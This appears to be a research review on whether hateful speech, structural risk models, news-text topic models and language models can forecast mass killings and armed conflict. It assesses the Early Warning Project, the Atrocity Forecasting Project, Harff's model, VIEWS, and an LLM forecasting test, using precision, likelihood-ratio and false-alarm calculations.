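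Research on this war has mostly relied on interviews and close reading. Ali and colleagues used interviews, focus groups and documents, and concluded that the use of social media as a weapon had intensified the violence. In *Hashtags, hatetags and social media campaigns in Ethiopia's Tigray conflict*, Orgeret, Mutsvairo and colleagues (2025) combined interviews with an analysis of tweets. They argue that hashtags such as #cockroach made hostility seem normal and helped the conflict to escalate. People who lived through the war can explain what a hashtag meant and how it frightened them, which researchers can't learn from a time series. But this evidence doesn't establish whether the hashtags became more common before or after particular massacres.

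More recent monitoring in Ethiopia has the same limitation. The online content that monitors flagged peaked in October 2024, at 24.8 per cent of all the cases they had tracked, a UNESCO official told allAfrica's *Ethiopia*. The peak coincided with fighting in the Amhara region and with Irreecha, a thanksgiving festival of the Oromo people. The official said the posts both mirrored and intensified tensions offline. A monthly peak during an ongoing conflict isn't enough to distinguish mirroring from intensifying.

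*Shifting Patterns of Extremist Discourse on Facebook* (Nefriana, Yan and colleagues, 2026) followed 32 hateful Facebook groups from July 2023 to June 2024. Negative posts surged after the war in Gaza began. Groups hostile to both Jews and Muslims, however, began to account for a larger share of posts a few weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and anti-Israel groups turned from politics to religion about two weeks before the attack. It is tempting to see these earlier changes as warnings in hindsight.

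Neither change is good evidence of a warning sign. The researchers found the groups by searching for hateful phrases in October and November 2023, so they may have selected groups that were becoming more active anyway. They also studied only one outbreak of war and used several measures for each type of group, so at least one was likely to change in the weeks before the war.

### Why mass killing is different

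Even if online posts reliably predicted hate crimes, they might not help much in predicting mass killing. In the British study, London's police recorded about 24 Islamophobic offences a week, enough to compare weeks with more offences to weeks with fewer. In most countries, no mass killing begins in a given decade, so researchers can't use data from one such country to test whether posts predict later killings. They have to combine data from many countries, where the same number of hateful posts may indicate very different levels of risk.

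The same effect is also less useful for predicting rarer events. If a surge in posts doubled London's hate crimes, the police would have 24 more to deal with that week and could prepare for them. If a similar surge doubled a country's chance of mass killing in the coming year from 1 to 2 per cent, it would be informative, but 98 out of 100 warnings based on such surges would still be false alarms.

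Hate crimes and mass killings also involve different people. Individuals or small groups commit many hate crimes, and they may well be among the people reading and writing hateful posts. Mass killings are usually organized by people in power, so the public's posts, like its answers to surveys, may give no sign that one is coming. A count of posts also gives a general's threat the same weight as a teenager's. Wiedlitzka and colleagues similarly distinguish the everyday hate they studied from long campaigns against a group by the most powerful people in a society, which they think are likely to end in serious violence. Their evidence that tweets follow crimes therefore doesn't rule out using leaders' speeches for early warning.

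The data are also likely to be least reliable where the danger is greatest. British and Spanish police recorded hate crimes committed by others, but in a mass killing, the state that keeps the records may also be the killer. Estimates of deaths in the Tigray war differ by almost half a million. Online speech can disappear at the same time if the government restricts internet access. Ali and colleagues describe government shutdowns in Ethiopia, and Stremlau's *Online speech offline violence* recounts how Sri Lanka's government blocked Facebook and WhatsApp during anti-Muslim riots in 2018. The remaining posts may come largely from people abroad, who can be furious even though they are far from the violence.

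Hate crime research is more likely to apply to communal riots and revenge attacks between neighbours, which are local, fairly frequent and often loosely organized, and which sometimes grow into much larger violence. A useful next study would collect daily counts of civilian deaths and hateful posts by district, across many conflicts and quiet periods. It would need to test whether the posts improve predictions of next week's deaths beyond a baseline that includes recent violence and news reports, which forecasters already use. An improvement would be better evidence for monitoring than another correlation between tweets and hate crimes in a peaceful city.

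## The record of atrocity forecasting models

Speech data would also have to improve on structural models, which researchers have used since the early 2000s to list the countries most at risk of genocide or mass killing. The lists that are old enough to compare with what happened did much better than guesswork, but most of the countries they named had no new atrocity in the period covered.

### How the Early Warning Project ranks countries

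Each year the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project ranks countries, 168 of them in recent editions, by their risk of a new mass killing within two years. According to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), the aim is to find the countries that now look most like those where a mass killing began a year or two later. The staff start with more than 30 variables, including population, infant mortality, coup attempts, battle deaths, bans on political parties and past mass killings. A logistic regression, fitted to records going back to 1960, turns these into a probability:

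log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of an onset, each x is a variable and each b is its weight. With so many variables and so few onsets, an ordinary regression would fit coincidences that won't recur. The project therefore uses a method called the elastic net, which penalizes large weights. In its usual form, it picks the weights that minimize:

misfit to past data + λ·[α·Σ|b| + (1 − α)·Σb²]

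λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The sum of absolute values pushes the weights of unhelpful variables to zero, which drops them from the model. The sum of squares shrinks the other weights and spreads them across variables that rise and fall together. If the project added a speech index that mostly tracked civil war and repression, the index would probably get a small weight or none.

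To test the model, the project fitted it to earlier years and compared its forecasts with later events. About two in three of the countries that later had a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30, whereas 30 countries picked at random would have included fewer than one in five of them. But a new mass killing begins in only about 1.4 per cent of countries a year, or four or five countries in two years. About three of those would be in the top 30, and the other 27 or so countries on the list would have no new mass killing.

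The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* summarizes the 2025–26 edition, which ranks Myanmar first, followed by Chad, Sudan and India. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that India's estimated risk was 7.5 per cent, the highest of any country without a mass killing already under way. India joined that group in August 2024, when the Early Warning Project decided that a mass killing by Maoist rebels, which it dates from 2004, had ended in 2019.

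The rankings are slow to reflect new events. The 2025–26 forecast uses data from 2024 and came out in mid-December 2025, when almost half of its two-year period had passed. That same week, the Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Trouble Has Horns to Hold* (2025) warned that northern Ethiopia was again close to war, with a high risk of mass atrocities. The new ranking placed Ethiopia 13th, down from seventh. Daily speech data might help fill this gap.

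A tool on the project's website shows how a change in one variable would affect a country's risk. Bangladesh's 2024–25 estimate would have risen from 4.9 to 8 per cent if political killings had become systematic, with top leaders approving or inciting them. This multiplies the odds of mass killing by about 1.7, which is modest for such a drastic change. A speech index would have to be very informative to shift the forecast more than that.

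A country's ranking can also change because the model was adjusted. South Sudan rose from 86th to 18th between two editions of the Early Warning Project's rankings although the data about it had hardly changed, and the project attributes the jump to minor adjustments to the model. Researchers testing whether speech data improve a forecast should therefore use several versions of the model, because the result could depend on the version.

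### Onsets since the rankings began

The Early Warning Project has published its assessments since 2014. Its *State of the World* (2022) and the 2023 update together list eight mass killings that began in 2014 or later.

| Year | Country | Perpetrators and victims |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Iraq | Government forces against Sunnis |
| 2015 | Ethiopia | Government forces against Oromo civilians |
| 2016 | Myanmar | Army against the Rohingya |
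| 2016 | Philippines | Government forces against people accused of using or selling drugs |
| 2019 | Burkina Faso | Islamist groups against suspected government supporters |
| 2020 | Ethiopia | Government and Eritrean forces against Tigrayans |
| 2021 | Myanmar | Army against suspected opponents of the junta |
| 2023 | Sudan | Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a militia, against non-Arab civilians in Darfur |

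At least five of the eight began in countries where another mass killing was already under way, according to the project's dates. A forecaster could have flagged those five without a model by listing every country with a continuing mass killing. New information would be more valuable for cases like the Philippines and Burkina Faso, where recent history gave less warning.

The Early Warning Project's founders found its early results encouraging. In *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, they reported that Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan had all ranked among the highest-risk countries before state-led mass killings began there, but said the record was too short to grade with much confidence. The project now dates the Nigerian killing to 2009, well before the founders thought it had begun, so Nigeria is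 a doubtful success. Myanmar's rank before the 2021 coup was fairly high but not alarming. According to the project, it was 17th in the last assessment whose data predated the coup.

The Early Warning Project has changed its dates for several cases, including Nigeria. At first it found no new mass killings in 2019, though Burkina Faso came closest, and none in 2020. It later dated the killing in Burkina Faso to 2019 and the killing of Tigrayans to 2020. Once a campaign has killed 1,000 civilians within a year, the project dates its onset to the first year in which the campaign killed more than 100. The staff did not add Burkina Faso until August 2024, so a warning about the country issued in early 2019 would have looked like a false alarm for five years.

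### The Atrocity Forecasting Project's lists

The Atrocity Forecasting Project, based at the Australian National University, forecasts only genocides and politicides (campaigns to destroy a group because of its political opposition). Each forecast lists 15 countries. The project's model uses 19 predictors, none of which measures speech. Some of them change quickly, such as elections, wars in neighbouring states and guerrilla tactics.

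In *Genocide Forecasting*, Goldsmith and Butcher checked the project's list for 2011–15, which they had helped produce. They used three records of what happened, because experts disagree about which events count as genocide. The records came from the Political Instability Task Force, Genocide Watch and warnings by the United Nations' special advisers on atrocities.

| Record of events | Countries affected | On the list of 15 | Share caught | AUC |
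|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force's genocides and politicides | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.96 |
| Genocide Watch's "extermination" stage | 9 | 4 | 44% | 0.81 |
| UN warnings | 13 | 5 | 38% | 0.86 |

(Goldsmith and Butcher's own table gives 33 per cent for UN warnings, because it omits a warning about Burundi that they count in the text.)

By the task force's record, 14 of the 15 countries on the list were false alarms, despite a near-perfect AUC of 0.96. Only two onsets occurred, so one more or one fewer success would have changed the result greatly. The UN record has more cases but is a weaker test, because a UN warning is evidence that officials were worried, not that an atrocity took place. The list also came out in August 2012, after the violence in Libya and Syria had begun, so nobody could have used it to prepare for those two crises. The test was still fair, because the model used no data from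 after 2010.

The forecast for the Central African Republic was a more useful success. The country ranked first on the list, while the International Crisis Group, a research organization that monitors wars, signaled serious concern only after a coup there in 2013.

Goldsmith and Butcher also compared their lists with those of the Genocide Prevention Advisory Network, a group of experts. Two of the network's members, Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr, built the statistical model that produced its lists, so the comparison does not show whether models do better than expert judgement. Over three years, eight of the 45 entries on the Atrocity Forecasting Project's lists matched a UN warning (18 per cent), compared with seven of the 57 on Harff and Gurr's lists (12 per cent). The paper gives the second figure as 15 per cent because it counts 40 false alarms, although its yearly figures add up to 50. The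 difference between the two sets of lists was not statistically significant.

The project's later lists had mixed results, judged by the mass killings in the table of onsets above. The 2016–20 list included none of the four countries where new mass killings began: Myanmar, the Philippines, Burkina Faso and Ethiopia. Myanmar had been sixth on the previous list and dropped off just as the army's attacks on the Rohingya began. The 2021–23 list included both countries with new onsets, Myanmar and Sudan, but it was published two months after Myanmar's coup. This is only a rough check, because some of these events may not count as genocide or politicide. Still, the difference between the two lists' results shows that little can be learned from a single forecast period.

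The Atrocity Forecasting Project's *The Forecasts* (2024) puts Afghanistan, Pakistan and Somalia at the top of its current list, which covers 2024–26. The researchers produced the list in February 2024 using data through 2022, after withdrawing an earlier version because of a data error. Syria's ninth-place ranking looks like a success, because in March 2025, three months after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, forces aligned with the new government killed more than 1,000 people on the Syrian coast, most of them civilians from the Alawite minority. The Early Warning Project did not include Syria in its top 30 for 2024–25.

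The current list covers only new campaigns of killing. It omits Sudan and Myanmar, where armed groups have killed many civilians since 2024, but most of this violence continued earlier campaigns, so the omissions may not be errors. The list can't be given a final score until coders determine when each campaign began, which took five years for Burkina Faso.

### Harff's model and the ideology of rulers

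The model that Harff built for a US government task force comes closest to including speech. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 to find what distinguished the 35 in which genocide or politicide took place. Six factors raised the risk: a history of political upheaval, an earlier genocide, autocratic rule, little foreign trade, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and an "exclusionary ideology" among the rulers.

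Harff defines an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with an overriding purpose or principle that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain groups of people. She coded it by hand from political reference books, and a separate team repeated the coding. The category covers strict Marxist-Leninist governments, states ruled by Islamic law that don't tolerate other religions, rigidly anticommunist regimes, and governments that claim the superiority of one ethnic group. It also covers strict secular nationalists who keep religious movements out of politics, as in Turkey and Egypt.

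The odds of genocide or politicide were 2.55 times higher under rulers with such an ideology, though the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.07). In a country in crisis with none of the other risk factors, the ideology would raise the probability from 2.8 to 6.9 per cent.

Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned*, found a flaw in how Harff timed her data. She used figures from the year before the killing for crises that led to genocide, but from a single year near the start of the crisis for the others. The model therefore never had to distinguish the year just before a genocide from earlier years of the same crisis. Genocide also followed 28 per cent of the cases in the data, but less than 3.5 per cent of all the years that countries spent in crisis. Reading the results as yearly forecasts would therefore overstate the number of genocides by a factor of about eight.

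Hazlett refitted the model with figures from the year before each crisis began. Earlier genocides and minority rule were no longer predictive, but exclusionary ideology became a stronger predictor, with odds about 3.7 times higher (p = 0.02). This is probably the best statistical evidence that rulers' stated beliefs can improve a forecast that already includes upheaval, regime type and trade.

Harff's finding on exclusionary ideology is only indirect evidence for monitoring speech. Her factor measures doctrine, which can last for decades. She coded China, Laos, Vietnam and North Korea as exclusionary through 1998, so the factor was little help in predicting when killing would start in any of them. A government can also hold such a doctrine without calling anyone vermin. Harff's examples of the labels that rulers gave their victims include "class enemies" and "counterrevolutionaries", and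 she classed 25 of the 37 episodes on her full list as politicides. Her results support reading official speeches and party programmes more than counting the public's posts.

Hand coding is also open to hindsight bias, because coders who know which countries had genocides may find exclusionary doctrines more easily there. Harff's definition of genocide creates another problem. It requires evidence of intent, and she lists hate propaganda by elites as one sign of intent. If killings are more likely to be classed as genocide when such propaganda accompanies them, propaganda will seem to predict genocide better than it does. A count of civilian deaths, like the Early Warning Project's, mostly avoids this problem.

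### Why current models leave speech out

Neither the Early Warning Project nor the Atrocity Forecasting Project includes a variable for what people say about a group. The Early Warning Project comes closest, with ratings of government censorship and freedom of discussion. These measure whether people can speak freely, so a country can score well on both even if its newspapers call a minority a disease.

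The Early Warning Project says dangerous speech might be a useful predictor but leaves it out for lack of data. It requires public data that are updated regularly, cover nearly every country and go back at least to 1960. It also avoids data whose coders might have been influenced by knowing where mass killings took place.

Social media did not exist in 1960, so posts cannot provide the long historical record that these models need. Language models could score old newspapers and broadcast transcripts instead, but the surviving archives are uneven. A model trained on histories of Rwanda might also rate a 1993 transcript as more dangerous because of the 1994 genocide. The project tries to avoid the same bias in human coders. Forecasters could instead train a separate model on recent years only, as some do with news reports and as the conflict forecasting system VIEWS does with monthly data,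 but it would have far fewer mass killings to learn from.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a new system covers 168 countries and mass killing begins in 1 per cent of them each year, slightly below the historical rate. Suppose also that it flags 80 per cent of the countries where killing is about to begin and 10 per cent of the others.

| | Countries | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing begins | 1.68 | 1.68 × 0.80 = 1.3 |
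| No mass killing begins | 166.32 | 166.32 × 0.10 = 16.6 |

In an average year, about 1.3 alarms would be right and 17 would be wrong, a precision of 7.5 per cent. Precision is this low because there are about 100 times as many countries without an onset as with one, so even a 10 per cent false-positive rate produces many more false alarms than correct ones. For half of the alarms to be right, that rate would have to fall to 0.8 per cent.

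Frequent updates make false alarms harder to avoid. A yearly forecast has one chance a year to give a false alarm about a country, while a weekly speech index has 52. If the index gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet weeks, and each week were independent, 41 per cent of the quiet countries, or 68 of them, would have at least one false alarm by the end of the year. To keep that share to 10 per cent, the weekly rate would have to be about 0.2 per cent.

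Overall accuracy makes Harff's model look more useful than it is. The model classified about 73 per cent of the 126 crises correctly, but Hazlett points out that a forecaster who never predicted genocide would have been right 72 per cent of the time.

### Adding a speech signal to a forecast

In practice, analysts would use speech alongside a structural forecast. The likelihood ratio gives a simple way to combine them:

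new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. India's probability of 7.5 per cent therefore corresponds to odds of 0.075 / 0.925, or 0.081. Suppose a speech alarm occurs before 80 per cent of onsets and in 10 per cent of other cases, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. An alarm about India would multiply the odds by 8, raising them to 0.65, or a probability of about 39 per cent.

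That would be a large improvement, but the ratio should come from countries that the model already rates about as risky as India. The 10 per cent is calculated across all countries, including places like Norway, where neither the speech data nor the structural model gives cause for concern. The structural forecast already accounts for most of the information in the speech data. If 40 per cent of the similarly risky countries without a mass killing have similar speech, the likelihood ratio is only 2 (80 divided by 40), and the alarm raises India's estimated risk to about 14 per cent.

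A signal this weak can still be useful. Suppose that analysts use it to decide which of the Early Warning Project's 30 high-risk countries to study closely, and that mass killings will begin in three of them within two years.

| | Countries to study | Onsets among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural ranking alone | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| With a speech signal, likelihood ratio 2 | 13 | 2.4 | 18% |
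| With a speech signal, likelihood ratio 8 | 5 | 2.4 | 47% |

The weaker signal would cut the team's workload by more than half, but the team would stop watching 17 countries, and on average mass killing would begin in 0.6 of them. It would be safer to use the signal to decide which countries to study first, without dropping any.

The absence of hateful speech is also informative. With the weaker signal, a quiet year would lower India's estimated risk from 7.5 to about 2.6 per cent, but only if the quiet is real and not the result of an internet shutdown.

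All these calculations depend on ratios that nobody has measured for mass killing, and measuring them will take a long time. If the signal appeared before eight of the next ten onsets, the true share of onsets it precedes could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Errors in classifying posts would probably lower the ratio further.

### What missed cases and false alarms cost

Forecasters can catch more genocides if they accept more false alarms. Hazlett's corrected version of Harff's model covers 33 crises that led to genocide or politicide and 91 that did not. If analysts warn only when the estimated risk is at least 50 per cent, they give 25 warnings, of which 18 are right, and miss 15 cases. At a threshold of 25 per cent, they give 49 warnings, of which 27 are right, and miss six. The lower threshold catches nine more cases at the cost of 15 more false alarms. (Precision is so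 high here because the model looks only at countries already in crisis, and because Hazlett tested it on the cases used to fit it.)

Whether that is a good trade depends on what people do with the warning. A simple rule is to act when:

p × B > C

Acting on a warning is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent if killing was coming, multiplied by the probability of mass killing, exceeds the cost of acting. At a precision of 7.5 per cent, the action has to prevent harm worth more than 13 times its cost. At 14 per cent the figure is about seven times, and at 39 per cent it is about two and a half.

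Many useful measures, such as sending an analyst for a month, asking an embassy to talk to threatened communities or paying for local-language monitoring, cost so little that even a small chance of preventing thousands of deaths easily justifies them. Low precision is acceptable for such measures, provided that they do no harm when the alarm is false. The Early Warning Project uses its own ranking in this way. It asks policymakers to consider whether the top 30 countries are getting enough attention, and it calls the ranking a starting point for further research.

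Sanctions, evacuations and military deployments need much stronger evidence. They are expensive and can hurt the people they are supposed to protect, and a government may stop cooperating if it is publicly accused. Thirteen such interventions for every real case would be hard to defend.

False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate. *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities* (Woocher, 2007) says a warning office risks either neglecting a case that gets worse or seeming to cry wolf. The UN's special adviser on genocide had two full-time professional staff at the time. They could hardly have investigated 18 alarms a year in depth, and officials who had seen 17 come to nothing might have ignored the next one.

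Missed cases can do more damage than having no forecast if a low ranking persuades people that a country is safe. Haiti ranked 96th in the 2024–25 list although gangs were killing large numbers of civilians, including at least 115 in one attack. The low rank partly reflected Haiti's location in the Americas, where mass killings have been rarer. Harff's model can also miss cases because it considers only countries already in crisis. Woocher notes that 18 of the 39 genocides and politicides between 1955 and 2002 began less than a year after the crisis did. In Burundi in 1988, the crisis and the killing began in the same month, so a list drawn up that January would have left the country out.

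Some apparent false alarms may have been correct. Harff's model rated Indonesia as high-risk after President Suharto's government began to collapse in 1997, and the case counts as an error because no new genocide followed. Harff thinks international intervention in East Timor in 1999 prevented one. If warnings lead to effective action, their measured precision falls, so evaluators need to record how people responded to each alarm as well as whether killing followed.

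Woocher suggests that when it is unclear what events mean, analysts should err on the side of caution in a country with many long-term risk factors and worry less in a country with few. The likelihood ratio leads to the same advice. A speech alarm with a ratio of 8 would raise India's risk to 39 per cent, but it would raise the risk in a country that started at 0.1 per cent to only 0.8 per cent.

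## Forecasting conflict from news text and with language models

The closest test so far of whether text improves forecasts of political violence uses newspaper articles to predict armed conflict rather than mass killing. Armed conflict is much more common, so researchers can check their forecasts against hundreds of outbreaks and escalations instead of a handful of mass-killing onsets.

### Topics from five million articles

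Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics*, describe a system that publishes monthly conflict forecasts for more than 170 countries. They collect articles from 1989 onward that name a country or its capital in the headline or opening paragraph. The sources are the *New York Times*, the *Economist*, the Associated Press, LatinNews and the BBC's monitoring service, which supplies about 70 per cent of the articles.

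A topic model then reduces the articles to 15 topics. It treats each article as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words that tend to appear together, such as "economy", "inflation" and "investment". Nobody tells the program which topics to look for. For each country and month, it calculates the share of the news that each topic takes up, then smooths the result so that recent months count most:

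X_T = Σ 0.8^(T−t)·w_t·x_t / Σ 0.8^(T−t)·w_t

Here x_t is the topic's share in month t, w_t is the number of words in that month's articles, and X_T is the smoothed share in the current month, T. A month's weight shrinks by a fifth with each month that passes, so it halves in about three months.

The smoothed shares go into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. The other inputs are the amount of news about the country, its population and its history of violence. The main forecast is the chance of armed conflict in the next 3 or 12 months. Mueller and colleagues define armed conflict as at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, or 25 deaths in a country of 50 million.

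They tested the system on the years from 2010 onward, and for each month they used only articles and deaths from before that month.

The topics capture what articles are about but not how they describe people. An article that defends a minority and one that calls it vermin could have much the same mix of topics. Success with news topics would therefore support monitoring text in general, but it would provide little evidence for monitoring dehumanizing speech in particular.

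### Outbreaks after a long peace

Past violence is the best predictor of future violence, because many countries get stuck in repeated wars. It is much less help in a country that has been quiet for years. Mueller and colleagues therefore give separate results for "hard" onsets, which come after more than 60 months of peace. They compared a model that used text without any history of violence to one that used both. These are the results for armed conflict within 12 months:

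| | AUC, all onsets | AUC, after long peace | Average precision, all onsets | Average precision, after long peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.87–0.88 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Text and history | 0.92–0.93 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

Average precision is the precision of the alarms averaged over every level of recall. Random guessing would score about the base rate, which is a few per cent for countries that have long been at peace.

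Mueller and colleagues say that text adds significant predictive power in these hard cases. The table can't confirm this because it shows how much history adds to text. Measuring how much text adds to history would require the score of a model with history alone. The figures are consistent with the claim, since leaving out history lowers average precision much less after a long peace (by 0.04) than across all onsets (by 0.19). But the text-only model also includes population and the amount of news, so the topics may not account for all of its score.

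Even the combined model gives mostly false alarms for countries that have long been at peace. At a threshold that catches 20 per cent of outbreaks in these countries, about 20 per cent of its alarms are right. That is still well above the base rate, and could justify a closer look at a country that nobody was worried about. Across all onsets, the model can catch more than half with a precision above 80 per cent.

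Text alone is more sensitive to change. In a separate test of whether violence would move to a higher or lower level over the next three months, the text-only model correctly classified 82 per cent of 1,345 escalations, compared with 71 per cent for the combined model, a difference of about 150. But it also misclassified 48 per cent of the 21,344 country-months in which the level stayed the same, compared with 13 per cent for the combined model, or about 7,500 more mistakes. A signal based on dehumanizing speech might likewise respond to real escalations but also to much else.

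Text has one clear practical advantage, which is that the text-only forecast comes out in the first week of the month, while the combined forecast has to wait until after the 20th for new death counts.

### VIEWS and the ten deadliest countries

The best-known public system of this kind is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Every month it uses data on past violence, economic and social conditions, climate, geography and political institutions to forecast battle deaths up to three years ahead. According to PRIO (2025), it correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023.

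That record is hard to judge without a baseline. Most large wars last longer than a year, so a list of last year's deadliest countries would also include many of this year's. Sudden wars are a better test. The VIEWS top ten for 2026 did not include Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. The omission will count as a miss only if Iran ends the year in the actual top ten, but past death tolls would not have predicted the date of the attack.

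Other evidence also suggests that most of the accuracy of conflict forecasts comes from data on past violence. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the places and times of earlier violence. It had higher average precision than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used data on protests, geography, politics and the economy. This was true for all three types of violence tested, including one-sided violence, meaning attacks by armed groups or governments on civilians.

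Establishing whether the forecasts prevent any violence is even harder. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use them, but that the VIEWS team rarely learns how because the subject is politically sensitive.

### A contest against simple rules

VIEWS has organized two forecasting contests that compare complex models with very simple ones. In the first, teams predicted changes in the level of violence in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021 (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues 2022, *United they stand*). Most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change, according to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues 2025). PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that a combination of all the entries did better than the average entry.

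For the second contest, 13 teams predicted monthly battle deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. They had to give the probability of each possible death toll, so that they could express a small risk of a very large war. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that x people or fewer will die. H(x) is 0 when x is below the actual death toll and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose a team gives a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 101. If nobody dies, it scores 1.01, and if 101 people die, it scores 81.81. A team that was certain nobody would die would score 0 in the first case and 101 in the second. The penalty for a cautious warning that turns out to be unnecessary is therefore small.

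Hegre and colleagues also scored several simple rules on the years 2018 to 2023. These are the averages at country level:

| Rule | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| Nobody will die anywhere | 56.84 |
| The latest monthly death toll will continue, with some random variation | 158.16 |
| Any death toll from any country in the past 20 years is equally likely | 56.17 |
| Any of the country's own past 12 monthly death tolls is equally likely | 49.36 |

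The organizers call the last rule Conflictology. It uses no theory, political information or text, and it can be calculated in a spreadsheet. In February 2025, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading the contest in forecasting violence both for whole countries and for small grid squares.

Only one team, Mueller, Rauh and their colleagues, used news topics in its entry, combining their 15 topics with the history of violence. At country level, two statistical models without news topics were close behind Conflictology, so the team's entry could have ranked no higher than fourth at that point.

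This result is discouraging for text, but it doesn't settle whether text adds predictive information, because the entries differed in many other ways. The news entry might have done even worse without its topics. The result of the first contest is also a reason to keep a model that loses on its own, since its errors may differ from those of the other models and adding it can improve a combined forecast.

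Simple rules do so well partly because peace is so common. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) note that fewer than 0.4 per cent of the grid squares in their data have any battle deaths in an average month. A forecast of zero is therefore almost always right, and a model that predicts violence is marked down for it nearly everywhere. Their entry, which did not use news text, consistently beat the simple rules for 2018 to 2023, most clearly in countries with some violence, but it trailed Conflictology in the live contest in February 2025. The researchers add that existing systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out there, a weakness that structural models of mass killing share.

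### Battle deaths are not mass killings

The contest covered only state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. Its data put deliberate attacks on civilians in a separate category. If an army fought rebels in one province and massacred unarmed villagers in another, a perfect forecast of battle deaths could leave out the massacre.

Mueller and colleagues count killings of civilians together with all other deaths from organized violence. Their threshold of 25 deaths in a country of 50 million is far below the Early Warning Project's threshold of 1,000 civilian deaths from one group. A model could learn to predict small clashes without being able to predict which of them will turn into a campaign against a whole people.

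Since mass killings mostly happen during wars, better forecasts of war would still help somewhat. But dehumanizing speech, if it has any special value, should help most in predicting whether fighters will target civilians, which these models don't try to predict. News topics could fail to forecast battles even if speech can forecast attacks on civilians, or the reverse.

### Measuring peace from media language

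Some researchers have tried to estimate a country's level of peace from the language of its news. In *AI application gives users real-time feedback on the level of peace*, Gilda, Dungarwal and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on about 700,000 online news articles from 18 countries. They labelled every article from a country "high peace" or "low peace" according to existing international ratings of that country. The networks correctly classified about 97 per cent of articles outside the training set.

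This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the new articles came from the same 18 countries. A network could have learned to recognize Canadian or Nigerian news from place names or spelling and matched it to the country's label. When Gilda and colleagues tried the networks on a different collection of articles from 16 countries, half of them peaceful, accuracy fell to between 70 and 73 per cent. The networks failed on transcripts of YouTube videos.

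The networks did not forecast anything. Their labels came from existing ratings of countries, so they were estimating something a reader could look up. A forecasting test would use this year's articles to predict next year's rating, and the predictions would have to be more accurate than simply assuming the rating stays the same. That would be hard, since such ratings usually change slowly.

Two findings from this research are still useful for monitoring. Gilda and colleagues had language models rate 52 YouTube videos on five scales, including one from compassion to contempt. The models' ratings accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in human experts' ratings, compared with 3 per cent for methods that scored individual words. Language models can therefore measure contempt in speech fairly well, whether or not contempt predicts violence. In the team's earlier work, the words that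 best separated peaceful countries from less peaceful ones were not those that social scientists had expected. The most useful words for forecasting might likewise have nothing to do with vermin or disease.

### Language models that answered by country

Forecasters could ask a language model for a prediction directly instead of turning text into numbers for another model. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested this in 22 countries by asking whether deaths from armed conflict in the next 30 days would exceed 130 per cent of the recent level. Of the 660 test cases, 132 were real escalations. The language models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, received the name of the country and the dates. A logistic regression received eleven figures about the past few weeks, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising, but not the name of the country.

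Nemkova also measured the attention each country got by dividing the number of English-language news articles by the number of conflict events. Israel had 63.9 articles per event, more than 200 times Myanmar's 0.29. The other countries with the least coverage were the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan, the Central African Republic, Yemen, Somalia and Burkina Faso.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and are high only when both P and R are high.

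| | Least covered (53 escalations in 210 cases) | Middle (74 in 330) | Most covered (5 in 120) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3 with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

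In the seven least covered countries, Llama predicted escalation every time. It scored slightly better than the regression, but its answers could not distinguish a dangerous month from an ordinary one. In the most covered countries (Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland), GPT-4o always predicted no escalation and missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into categories instead of forecasting.

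The design made that result likely. A country's name doesn't change from month to month, so a model given only the name has little basis for changing its answer, while the regression had data on whether deaths were already rising. Both language models' training data also end within the period studied, so the data may include reports of some of the outcomes, which would normally have raised the models' scores.

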